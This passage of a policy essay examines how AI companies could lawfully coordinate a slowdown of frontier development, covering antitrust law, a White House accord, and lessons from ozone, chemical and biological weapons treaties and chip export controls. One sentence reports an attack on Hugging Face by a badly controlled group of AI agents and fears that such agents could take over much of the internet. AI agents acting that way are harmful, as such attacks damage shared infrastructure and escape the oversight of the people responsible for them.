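The illustrative company would wait if all its rivals waited, but it cannot be sure that they will. A rival that plans to proceed has good reason to hide its plan. An agreement gives each company some assurance that the others will wait.

The assurance the companies need depends on how much one of them could gain by cheating. In the earlier example, a company proceeding alone would gain $0.4bn and expect to lose $0.5bn, so it would have no reason to cheat. But suppose having the only new model on the market also let it take $1bn of business from its rivals. It would then gain $1.4bn and break the agreement. Its rivals would reason the same way. If all the companies proceeded, the business they took from one another would cancel out, and each would be $0.1bn worse off than if they had all waited.

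This is a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also says. A promise is not enough, because the companies also need to detect cheating and penalise it. Detection is difficult because, as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out, a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's delay in training its next model, since nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one.

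An agreement also cannot help if the prize for winning is too large. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-player race, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, with four possible outcomes: both players pause, both race, the leader pauses while the other tries to catch up, or both would prefer to pause but each fears that the other will not. Agreements are most useful in the last case, which becomes less likely as the winner's advantage grows.

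According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories signed a statement in July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a badly controlled group of agents could do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group with similar flaws could take over much of the internet. Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside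 evaluators would confirm that they had.

Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, which he later wanted the law to require. Anthropic promised to accept them whatever its rivals did. The evaluators would make an agreement easier to verify. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones.

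In an example from the law firm Holland & Knight, companies might agree under the plan that if a model could exploit software flaws by itself at a certain success rate, its developer would have to pass specified safety tests before continuing. Companies might also agree to limit the computing power they use for training, or how far they use AI to improve AI.

Amodei considers regulation the most effective way to slow the industry because it also binds companies that refuse to cooperate, according to *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* in The American Conservative. But laws take time, so he wants companies to set standards together in the meantime, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. It quotes him as writing that the US government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

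It is unclear how much such a waiver would achieve, because permission to discuss safety might not include permission to agree on a delay, and an agreed delay is what would change a company's release decision. AI companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

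Other chief executives supported Amodei in more general terms. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote only "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the full plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump rejected a slowdown.

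OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, and he saw no need for a waiver to let them discuss it. His view is compatible with Amodei's if the talks are about technical dangers, but not if they are about when each company will release its next model.

### Why a slowdown might be an illegal cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors as illegal *per se*, that is, without examining their effects. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. If all the bakeries in a town agree to bake less bread, prices rise just as they would if the bakeries had fixed them.

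Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. They look at the purpose of a restriction and weigh its benefits to competition against its harms. Companies can therefore defend a restriction by showing that it benefits competition, which the per se rule does not allow.

Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction of output, because the agreement limits the quality of what competitors sell and how fast they improve it. Customers would have to use older models for longer, and the companies would be under less pressure to improve them. If a court found that restricting output was the agreement's only purpose, a safety justification would probably not make it lawful.

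The Supreme Court rejected such a justification in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). A professional body had banned engineers from bidding against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The court held that nobody could defend a restriction under the Sherman Act by arguing that competition itself was unreasonable. Amodei's case for pacing is uncomfortably similar to the engineers' argument, since he believes that competition makes AI companies less careful.

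The companies could argue instead that joint safety work gives customers a better product, though this is less convincing for catastrophes that mainly harm people who aren't customers. They might also benefit from courts' reluctance to apply the per se rule to unfamiliar arrangements. But relying on this would be risky, because people who win private antitrust suits can collect three times their losses and the government can prosecute executives.

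### Legal routes for cooperation

Under the doctrine of *ancillary restraints*, courts apply the rule of reason to a restriction that a legitimate joint project reasonably needs. Suppose three developers test one another's models for the ability to help make biological weapons. They could probably agree not to use the results to copy one another's products, and perhaps even not to release a model until its joint tests were complete. A general cap on computing power would be much harder to defend, because the testing could go ahead without it.

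The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. If the participants notify the government, it also limits damages to actual losses rather than triple that amount. The Act could protect a joint safety laboratory and the sharing of its results. But it generally excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research or the sale of products they developed separately, so it would not protect a promise by each company to slow the development of its own models.

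In a 2014 policy statement, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cybersecurity threats were unlikely to break competition law. According to an analysis on Mondaq, the statement is a useful model for sharing AI vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques, but it does not settle whether companies may coordinate their release dates or the pace of development.

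Test results can be hard to classify as either safety warnings or commercial information. A company that shares a finding that its new model can break into a bank's computers warns others of a danger, but its rivals also learn how capable the model is and perhaps how soon it will go on sale. Companies could reduce this problem by sending their full results to an independent evaluator, which would pass on only what others need to protect themselves.

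A company that wants more certainty can request a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The department relaunched this programme on 8 July 2026. Less than a month later, it withdrew a letter it had issued to Institutional Shareholder Services in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). A letter could address release timing directly, but it would not stop customers or state attorneys general from suing, and the department could later change its position.

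Congress could remove those risks with an exemption. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out certain voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. An exemption for AI could similarly require an official to approve each delay and attend the meetings.

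| Route | Sharing test results | Agreeing on release timing |
|---|---|---|
| Ancillary restraints | Probably lawful as part of real joint testing | Perhaps a short delay that the testing requires |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Covers results of a joint research venture | Does not cover delays to members' own models |
| 2014 cybersecurity statement | Covers technical threats, and is a model for similar AI dangers | Does not cover it |
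| Business review letter | Can give reassurance | Can give reassurance, but does not prevent private suits |
| Exemption by Congress | Can protect it | Can protect it |

Companies can also slow down without an agreement. American law allows rivals to make the same choice independently, even if they watch one another closely. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, openness about capabilities makes this easier, so published reports from embedded evaluators could encourage restraint. But if executives met privately and then announced matching delays, a court might infer an agreement.

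Competing companies may lobby together for a law that slows all of them, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that the Sherman Act does not apply to joint attempts to influence legislation. If Congress then set the limits, the companies would no longer need to agree on limits among themselves.

### Do the companies need an exemption?

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He thinks they want barriers to entry that protect them from challengers. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, argued that a small group of companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. Gomez also has a commercial interest, because Cohere competes with those companies.

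An agreement among the leaders alone would give smaller rivals time to catch up, so it would be a poor way to protect a monopoly. Ferguson's objection is much stronger if regulation also binds the smaller rivals, because the leaders could then slow down without being overtaken while newcomers paid for audits and licences. An exemption would be less suspect if it expired after a few years, did not protect agreements on prices, and came with rules that spared small companies.

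Other officials see no need for an exemption because the law already permits legitimate cooperation. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said companies do not need to coordinate to deliver safe products and the law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said existing laws were enough to deal with dangerous products. Stanley Woodward, the Antitrust Division's current head, also thought the existing framework was sufficient and offered a meeting to any laboratory with a concern.

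They are probably right about sharing test results. They are less convincing about a slowdown, because a company can make its own product safe and still lose business to a rival that does not. Kanter's argument does not help with that problem, and existing product laws help only to the extent that developers expect to pay for the harm they cause.

Lawyers who advise companies disagree about how serious the risk is. Evan Miller of the law firm V&E believes companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). The Mondaq analysis warns that private claimants might sue over safety measures that regulators accept. Even existing cooperation could be open to challenge, according to *The “Safety” Cartel* (aicentral). A company that helps set a common safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches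 the market.

Official guidance would help, but companies have had no general guidelines on collaboration between competitors since the Biden administration withdrew the old ones in December 2024. The Justice Department and FTC asked for comments on new guidance in February 2026 (Amato 2026, *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments*), and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that they were still working on it. The Justice Department was considering guidance on AI safety in September, but neither agency appears to have issued any since October.

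The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, presents the views of a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed an antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance or prompt business review letters. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition.

### The German carmakers' agreement

In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875m for an agreement about cleaning diesel exhaust. Daimler also took part, but avoided a fine of about €727m because it revealed the cartel to the Commission.

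Diesel cars can remove harmful nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. Using more AdBlue can make the exhaust cleaner, but it requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014, the companies held regular technical meetings at which they agreed on tank sizes and refill ranges and shared estimates of how much AdBlue their cars would use. They had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, but the Commission found that they had avoided competing to do so.

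European competition law forbids agreements that limit technical development, even when the companies do not fix prices or divide up customers. This was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel solely for limiting technical development. It did not object to the carmakers cooperating on a standard filler neck, the quality of AdBlue or software for dosing it.

The carmakers held back a technology that would have protected people, whereas AI companies would be holding back one that might endanger them, so the case does not show that all agreements to limit technology harm the public. But AI companies could repeat the carmakers' mistake if they turned a common safety standard into a maximum, for example by agreeing that nobody would spend more than two weeks testing a model. A lawful standard should set only a minimum that each company is free to exceed.

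The case also shows that an American waiver would not protect companies in Europe. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for joining a cartel. The illustrative company could therefore owe up to $5bn for an unlawful agreement to wait, more than three times its maximum fine under the AI Act. European law allows some restrictive agreements if their benefits outweigh the harm and consumers receive a fair share of them, but the companies would have to prove this.

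### The White House Accord

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump also signed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

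The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, especially for dangers involving cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats. They would also try to prevent models from hacking other systems. An internal team and an independent auditor or evaluator would each check that these controls worked. An independent committee of each company's board would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems.

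The accord is not enforceable in court and sets no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". It does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company can therefore choose a lenient auditor, which is the weakness Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat. A company that falsely claimed to follow the accord might be sued for deceiving customers or investors, but one that openly abandoned it would mainly risk its reputation.

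The accord also places no limit on the pace of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that keeps every promise in the accord can still release its next model as fast as before, so the accord barely affects the release decision. It may help indirectly if outside auditors make companies more willing to believe one another. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the text leaves open the possibility of turning the accord's steps into law.

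The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The president's signature would not protect them if they used those meetings to agree on release dates. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and approved their joint purchases of surplus petrol, which kept prices up. The Supreme Court held that such approval gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised the scheme.

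## What the ozone and weapons treaties offered industry

Even if Congress allowed or ordered American AI companies to slow down together, developers in other countries could carry on. Only an agreement between governments could restrain them all, and no world government exists to enforce one. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals and the Chemical Weapons Convention dealt with this problem partly by giving companies commercial reasons to want their governments to join. An attempt to add inspections to the treaty on biological weapons failed.

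### Why states free-ride

The economist Scott Barrett has studied why some treaties change what countries do and others do not. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce a treaty, so it has to enforce itself by making members better off staying in than leaving. His models suggest that such treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource they are meant to protect.

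An example with invented numbers shows why. Ten identical countries emit a harmful chemical. Stopping costs a country $3.5bn and brings a benefit of $1bn to each of the ten, itself included. The world gains $10bn for each $3.5bn spent, but a country that acts alone loses $2.5bn. If all ten stop, each is $6.5bn better off than if none had. Any one of them could then free-ride, gaining another $2.5bn by resuming its emissions while the others did not.

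Many treaties have a minimum-participation clause, which brings them into force only after a set number of countries have ratified. If this treaty required all ten, each country would join if it believed the others would stick to the clause, because the alternative would be no treaty. But if one country refused, the other nine would still gain $5.5bn each by going ahead without it, so a country can stay out and expect them to drop the clause. The threat to abandon the treaty is believable only if losing one member would leave the rest worse off than with no treaty. Here that happens at four members, because four gain $0.5bn each but three would lose $0.5bn each, so the treaty ends up with four members and six free-riders.

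A non-party trade restriction can change this. Suppose each country also earns $1bn from trade with each of the others, and that members of the treaty may trade only with members. A country's gain from joining now depends on how many others have joined already:

| Others already in | Cost of stopping, less own benefit | Trade gained with members | Trade lost with outsiders | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
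| 0 | −$2.5bn | $0 | −$9bn | −$11.5bn |
| 3 | −$2.5bn | $3bn | −$6bn | −$5.5bn |
| 5 | −$2.5bn | $5bn | −$4bn | −$1.5bn |
| 6 | −$2.5bn | $6bn | −$3bn | $0.5bn |
| 9 | −$2.5bn | $9bn | $0 | $6.5bn |

A country gains from joining only after six others have joined, so countries may all join or all stay out, depending on what they expect of one another. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) find in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that linking trade to a shared benefit produces, at best, a coordination game of this kind. A minimum-participation clause is much more useful with the trade restriction than without it. If the treaty takes effect only once it has seven members, no country risks losing its trade by ratifying early, and the remaining three each gain $2.5bn or more by joining.

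Treaty members also lose trade if they ban it with outsiders, so they may not carry out the threat. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe. A trade ban is more credible if it also prevents leakage, the movement of production to countries outside the treaty. Members then have a reason to impose it even if it persuades no one to join.

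Some countries may need money as well. If one of the ten would get no benefit from stopping, the other nine could pay its full $3.5bn cost and still share a gain of $5.5bn. Barrett (2009) argues in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* that payments and trade restrictions work best together. The payment ensures that a poor country loses nothing by joining, which makes it fairer to restrict its trade if it refuses.

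Treaties must also deal with members that break their promises, although Barrett (1998) considers free-riding the tighter constraint. Under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, a country that emitted 100 tonnes too much was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. It could avoid this penalty by demanding a generous limit for that period or by not taking part. World Trade Organization rules are more effective because the injured country imposes the penalty. After the United States imposed illegal steel tariffs in 2002, the European Union prepared tariffs on goods including Florida citrus fruit. President George W. Bush withdrew the steel tariffs before the EU acted.

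### The Montreal Protocol

CFCs were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable, which made them ideal for refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The American company DuPont then had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. Meanwhile it argued against regulation, and a spokesman warned that CFC-related industries employed more than 200,000 Americans.

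*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) recounts that American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most of these sprays, but European governments did not follow. Maxwell and Briscoe report that American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market and that their spare capacity kept real prices flat for more than a decade. In the early 1980s scientists lowered their estimates of ozone loss, and the Reagan administration showed little interest in further rules. DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes because customers would not pay more for them while CFCs were on sale.

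British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. DuPont endorsed international limits in September 1986, and a year later 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. The United States had proposed cutting CFCs by 95%, while the Europeans had proposed a freeze. They agreed to a 50% cut by 1998 and a freeze from 1992 on halons, which are used mainly in fire extinguishers.

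The protocol could take effect in January 1989 only if at least 11 countries had ratified it and those countries had accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. The second condition mattered more to industry because it meant the protocol would not bind a company while leaving most of its large competitors free.

Article 4 restricts trade with non-parties. Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from them within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later to stop exporting the chemicals to them. A country that stayed out would therefore lose foreign customers if it made CFCs and foreign suppliers if it did not. The ban extends to products that contain the chemicals, such as air conditioners. Negotiators also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, but experts judged this impracticable. A non-party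 that proves it is meeting the treaty's limits can be exempt. Barrett says members never had to impose the restrictions, because the threat was enough. That makes their effect hard to measure, since nobody knows which countries would have joined without them.

Poor countries were harder to persuade to join. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had been responsible for over 90% of its CFCs. The protocol gave developing countries an extra ten years to comply, but India and China still stayed out. In London in 1990, rich countries agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of complying. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 rich countries had contributed more than $2.5bn. But they refused to make companies license their technology to developing countries, so DuPont and its main competitors kept control of the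 substitutes.

Members also agreed in London to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to the end of 1995 for rich countries. Developing countries had until 2010. Later decisions tightened the limits on HCFCs, which replaced many CFCs but still damage ozone. In 2016 members added HFCs to the treaty because they warm the climate, although they do not damage ozone. DuPont again supported regulation of a product it sold, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*.

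Emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95% by the time Sunstein wrote. In 2022 a scientific assessment for the United Nations projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. There has been at least one serious breach. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, where the authorities then acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell. Scientists detected the breach from air samples, without factory inspections, but only several years after it began.

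Some economists doubt that the protocol caused much of this success, because many countries cut their emissions before it took effect and by more than it required. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compare expected emissions with and without cooperation and conclude that the protocol made a difference. Early cuts are also weak evidence against it, since governments and companies could anticipate the rules. The treaty probably mattered most in developing countries, which had less reason to pay for substitutes themselves.

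### What the United States expected to gain

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated the costs and benefits to Americans of cutting CFCs with other countries and alone. Sunstein gives its figures in 1985 dollars:

| | Benefits | Costs | Net benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parties follow the protocol | $3,575bn | $21bn | $3,554bn |
| The United States acts alone | $1,373bn | $21bn | $1,352bn |

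Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer. The agency projected that skin cancer would kill more than five million Americans by 2165 if nobody limited CFCs. Acting alone would mainly have delayed the ozone loss. It would have reduced the loss by 2050 from 15.7% to 10.4%, but the loss by 2100 would still have been 49%, compared with 50% without any controls. With the protocol, the loss in 2100 would be 1.2%.

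Estimates that run to 2165 are bound to be rough, and the agency gave unusually high weight to deaths in the distant future. Daniel Magraw, commenting on Sunstein (2008), a later version of the article, questions whether cost-benefit analysis is reliable enough to support such comparisons. But even if the agency had overstated the benefits fiftyfold, they would still have exceeded the $21bn cost of acting alone. A separate analysis by the president's Council of Economic Advisers also strongly supported controls, and helped settle a dispute inside the Reagan administration.

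Sunstein concludes that the United States had good reason to act on ozone whatever other countries did, and better reason to get them to act too, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. DuPont therefore faced a government that might regulate CFCs even without a treaty.

### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont's leaders said they had followed the science. Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from DuPont officials, argue that the company was also pursuing profit and trying to avoid strict American regulation.

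CFCs had not been very profitable since the late 1970s, and DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. The substitutes were also harder to make, so fewer companies would compete. Suppose a company sells 100m kilograms of CFCs at $1 per kilogram and makes a profit of 5 cents on each, or $5m in total. If it could instead sell 30m kilograms of a substitute at $7 per kilogram, with a profit of $1 on each, it would earn $30m. It cannot make this switch alone, because its customers would buy CFCs from a rival for $1, so it needs a rule that binds the rival too.

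But profit alone does not explain why DuPont changed sides in 1986, because it would also have gained from such a rule in 1980, when it was helping to organise opposition to one. Expiring CFC patents do not explain the change either, since Smith (1998), in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, dates their expiry to the 1940s. DuPont also wanted the transition to take 20 to 30 years, although a faster one would have created the new market sooner.

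The threat of regulation fits the timing better. In 1986 EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine from building up. DuPont's environmental manager for CFCs and the head of the industry's lobbying group both believed strict American rules would come unless companies acted. DuPont had already seen what happened when American rules did not bind European producers, and an international treaty would bind them. DuPont also preferred the treaty's 50% cut to the faster phase-out it feared at home.

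A calculation by DuPont's own researchers also influenced the company in 1986. It showed that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss. The company acted without proof, since scientists still disagreed about what had caused the Antarctic ozone hole.

The best evidence for the company's account comes from March 1988. *Du Pont*, a paper by critics of the company, reports that chairman Richard Heckert told senators on the 4th that the science did not point to a need for dramatic cuts. On the 15th, a panel organised by NASA reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. On the 24th, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. A company official later told Congress that nobody that week had discussed the financial effect. Maxwell and Briscoe counter that managers had committed to substitutes in 1986 and knew the panel's findings would bring faster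 regulation.

DuPont most likely changed its position because it expected regulation, and the prospect of selling substitutes probably made a global treaty attractive. New evidence then brought forward the end of production. DuPont earned less from the change than it had hoped because electronics manufacturers switched to cleaning with water or to processes that needed no cleaning. Congress also taxed the windfall from scarcer CFCs and set an end date for some of the substitutes.

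### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention offered companies no new market. The treaty, which countries began signing in January 1993, bans the development, production and use of chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they have. Enforcing it means inspecting ordinary factories, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have peaceful uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in ink but can also be turned into mustard gas.

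The chemical industry helped to shape the inspections rather than fight them. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, advised negotiators during the 1980s, and companies in several countries let officials practise inspections at their plants. Industry representatives publicly backed a ban at a conference in Canberra in 1989. Companies earned almost nothing from chemical weapons, and Iraq's use of poison gas made with imported ingredients had embarrassed the industry. Helping to write the rules also let companies make sure that inspectors who knew little about commercial chemistry did not disrupt their work.

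The convention divides the most dangerous chemicals into three schedules:

| Chemicals | Inspection of plants | Trade with non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: nerve agents, mustard gas and others with few peaceful uses | Regular inspection of the few permitted sites | Banned |
| Schedule 2: ingredients and toxic chemicals with limited commercial uses | Up to 96 hours, with at least 48 hours' notice | Banned since April 2000 |
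| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene | Up to 24 hours, with at least 120 hours' notice | The buyer's government must certify peaceful use |

These limits protect trade secrets as well as production schedules. The convention has an annex on confidentiality, and inspectors may ask only for information they need. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection of any site, commercial or military. The host may cover sensitive equipment, remove papers and log off computers, but it must make every reasonable effort to show inspectors in another way that it is complying. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well this compromise would work in a serious dispute.

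In October 1996 Hungary became the 65th country to ratify the convention, which meant it would take effect 180 days later, on 29 April 1997. The US Senate had still not voted. The Chemical Manufacturers Association warned that staying out could cost its members as much as $600m a year in lost sales, because the trade restrictions would then apply to the United States. Opponents, led by Senator Jesse Helms, argued that inspections would expose trade secrets and that hostile countries would cheat anyway. The argument about trade secrets was much weaker because the industry itself supported inspections. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26, five days before it was due to take effect.

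The trade restrictions worked much as Barrett's theory predicts, by making it costly to stay out once enough other countries had joined. But the $600m figure was a lobbyist's estimate, and it equaled only about 1% of the industry's exports. The government also gave up little, because in 1985 Congress had already ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile. The Senate protected companies further by forbidding inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad, which made the inspections less useful.

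The convention now has 193 members, and in July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the members' declared stockpiles. Inspections did not stop Syria from using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013. International investigators established that it had done so, but detecting a breach is of limited use if a powerful country protects the offender, as Russia did when it used its veto in the UN Security Council to shield Syria.

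### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a large secret weapons programme, which Russia acknowledged in 1992. In 1995 members started negotiating a protocol that would have required countries to declare relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits and allow investigations of suspected breaches. By early 2001 the chairman had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. The United States rejected it on 25 July, and in December proposed ending the negotiators' mandate.

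American drug companies had opposed routine visits throughout and wanted inspectors to come only when there was evidence of a violation. A drug company's most valuable secret may be a strain of microbe or the conditions in which it grows, and an inspector who took a sample could obtain the results of years of research. The companies also had little to gain from the protocol, which offered them nothing comparable to the export sales that the chemical industry hoped to protect.

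The US government shared their concern about trade secrets but had other objections too. It did not believe that visits would catch a country that was cheating, because dangerous microbes occur in nature, a small sample can grow into a large stock in ordinary equipment, and a laboratory can destroy the evidence quickly. Officials also feared that visits would reveal secret research on defences against biological attack. In September 2001 the *New York Times* disclosed several such projects, including a test of how easily someone could build a small germ factory from commercial parts. Some countries also wanted the protocol to loosen Western export controls on biological equipment, which the United States was determined to keep.

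Satisfying the drug companies would probably not have saved the protocol, though its collapse is sometimes blamed on them. They wanted fewer and more limited visits, but catching cheats would have required more intrusive ones. Each concession to industry therefore strengthened the government's argument that the protocol would not work. European governments were still willing to accept the text because they thought some openness was better than none.

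### Which of these conditions AI has

Industry's position depended on what each treaty would cost it and what it could gain. The table compares the three cases with frontier AI:

| Condition | Ozone | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons protocol | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable substitute | Yes | Hardly needed, as companies earned little from weapons | Hardly needed, for the same reason | No close one |
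| Few producers | Yes | No | No | Yes at the frontier, but not for weaker models |
| Detectable breaches | Yes, from air samples | Often, through inspections | Rarely | Partly |
| Trade leverage | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Strong for chips, weak for models |

The lack of a substitute is a serious problem for AI. A refrigerator works about as well without CFCs, but a model that cannot find flaws in software is less useful to the programmers who would pay for it. Developers that are good at safety might still profit from strict common rules, much as DuPont expected to profit from its skill in making substitutes. But their incentive to support a treaty would be weaker than DuPont's, because safeguards add to the cost of a product that customers can already buy.

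Having few producers makes negotiation easier, but the Chemical Weapons Convention shows that it isn't essential. Inspectors can cover thousands of plants if the owners have little reason to obstruct them. AI developers would have more reason to obstruct inspectors, who would be limiting the activity that makes the developers money.

AI falls between chemical and biological weapons in how easily outsiders could detect a breach. A large data centre is hard to hide, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is training a model. A finished model is as easy to copy and conceal as a microbe. The methods chemical inspectors use to protect trade secrets could also protect developers' code and training data in data centres. But inspectors would have to look at the computing itself. Negotiators should expect the conflict that weakened the biological protocol, in which every protection for companies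 made cheating harder to find.

Trade leverage is more promising. Few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, so treaty members could refuse to sell them to countries that stayed out. Keeping out a model that anyone can download would be much harder.

AI also lacks some advantages that the table omits. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* attributes part of Montreal's success to strong scientific agreement and an easily explained danger, skin cancer. Experts disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is. The ozone treaty cost the United States little by its own estimates, and the chemical treaty banned weapons the country was already destroying. An AI treaty would ask governments to hold back a technology they expect to bring wealth and military power, so they may resist even if the companies agree.

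DuPont also supported a treaty only after it became convinced that stricter American rules were coming. AI companies have less reason to fear such rules while the president rejects mandatory licensing. If they saw domestic regulation as a real possibility, they might be more willing to support an international agreement, even before Congress passed a law.

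## Export controls on AI chips

A treaty's members could refuse to sell AI chips to non-members, but this would work only if they could control where the chips ended up. The United States has tried to do this on its own since October 2022, when it began restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Its main aim is to keep China from using AI for weapons and cyberattacks. Although the restrictions do not slow American developers, they show how far a government can contain a technology by controlling a component that few companies can make, and what happens when it relies on those companies to turn customers away.

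### Why chips are easier to control than models

Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of specialised processors. Nvidia designs most of these, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the vast majority of Nvidia's. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of machines that print the finest circuits. A few governments could therefore cut off most of the supply. The United States also claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so a chip going from Taiwan to Malaysia may need an American licence.

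Large clusters of chips are hard to hide. A cluster of 100,000 of Nvidia's older but still powerful H200 chips would fill about 12,500 servers and draw 125 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. That is more than a fifth of the capacity of all Hong Kong's data centres. A single server holds eight chips and draws only about 10 kilowatts, so it is much easier to hide. Smugglers can move servers in small shipments, and customers who rent computing power over the internet don't need to move any servers.

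### What a seller gains from China

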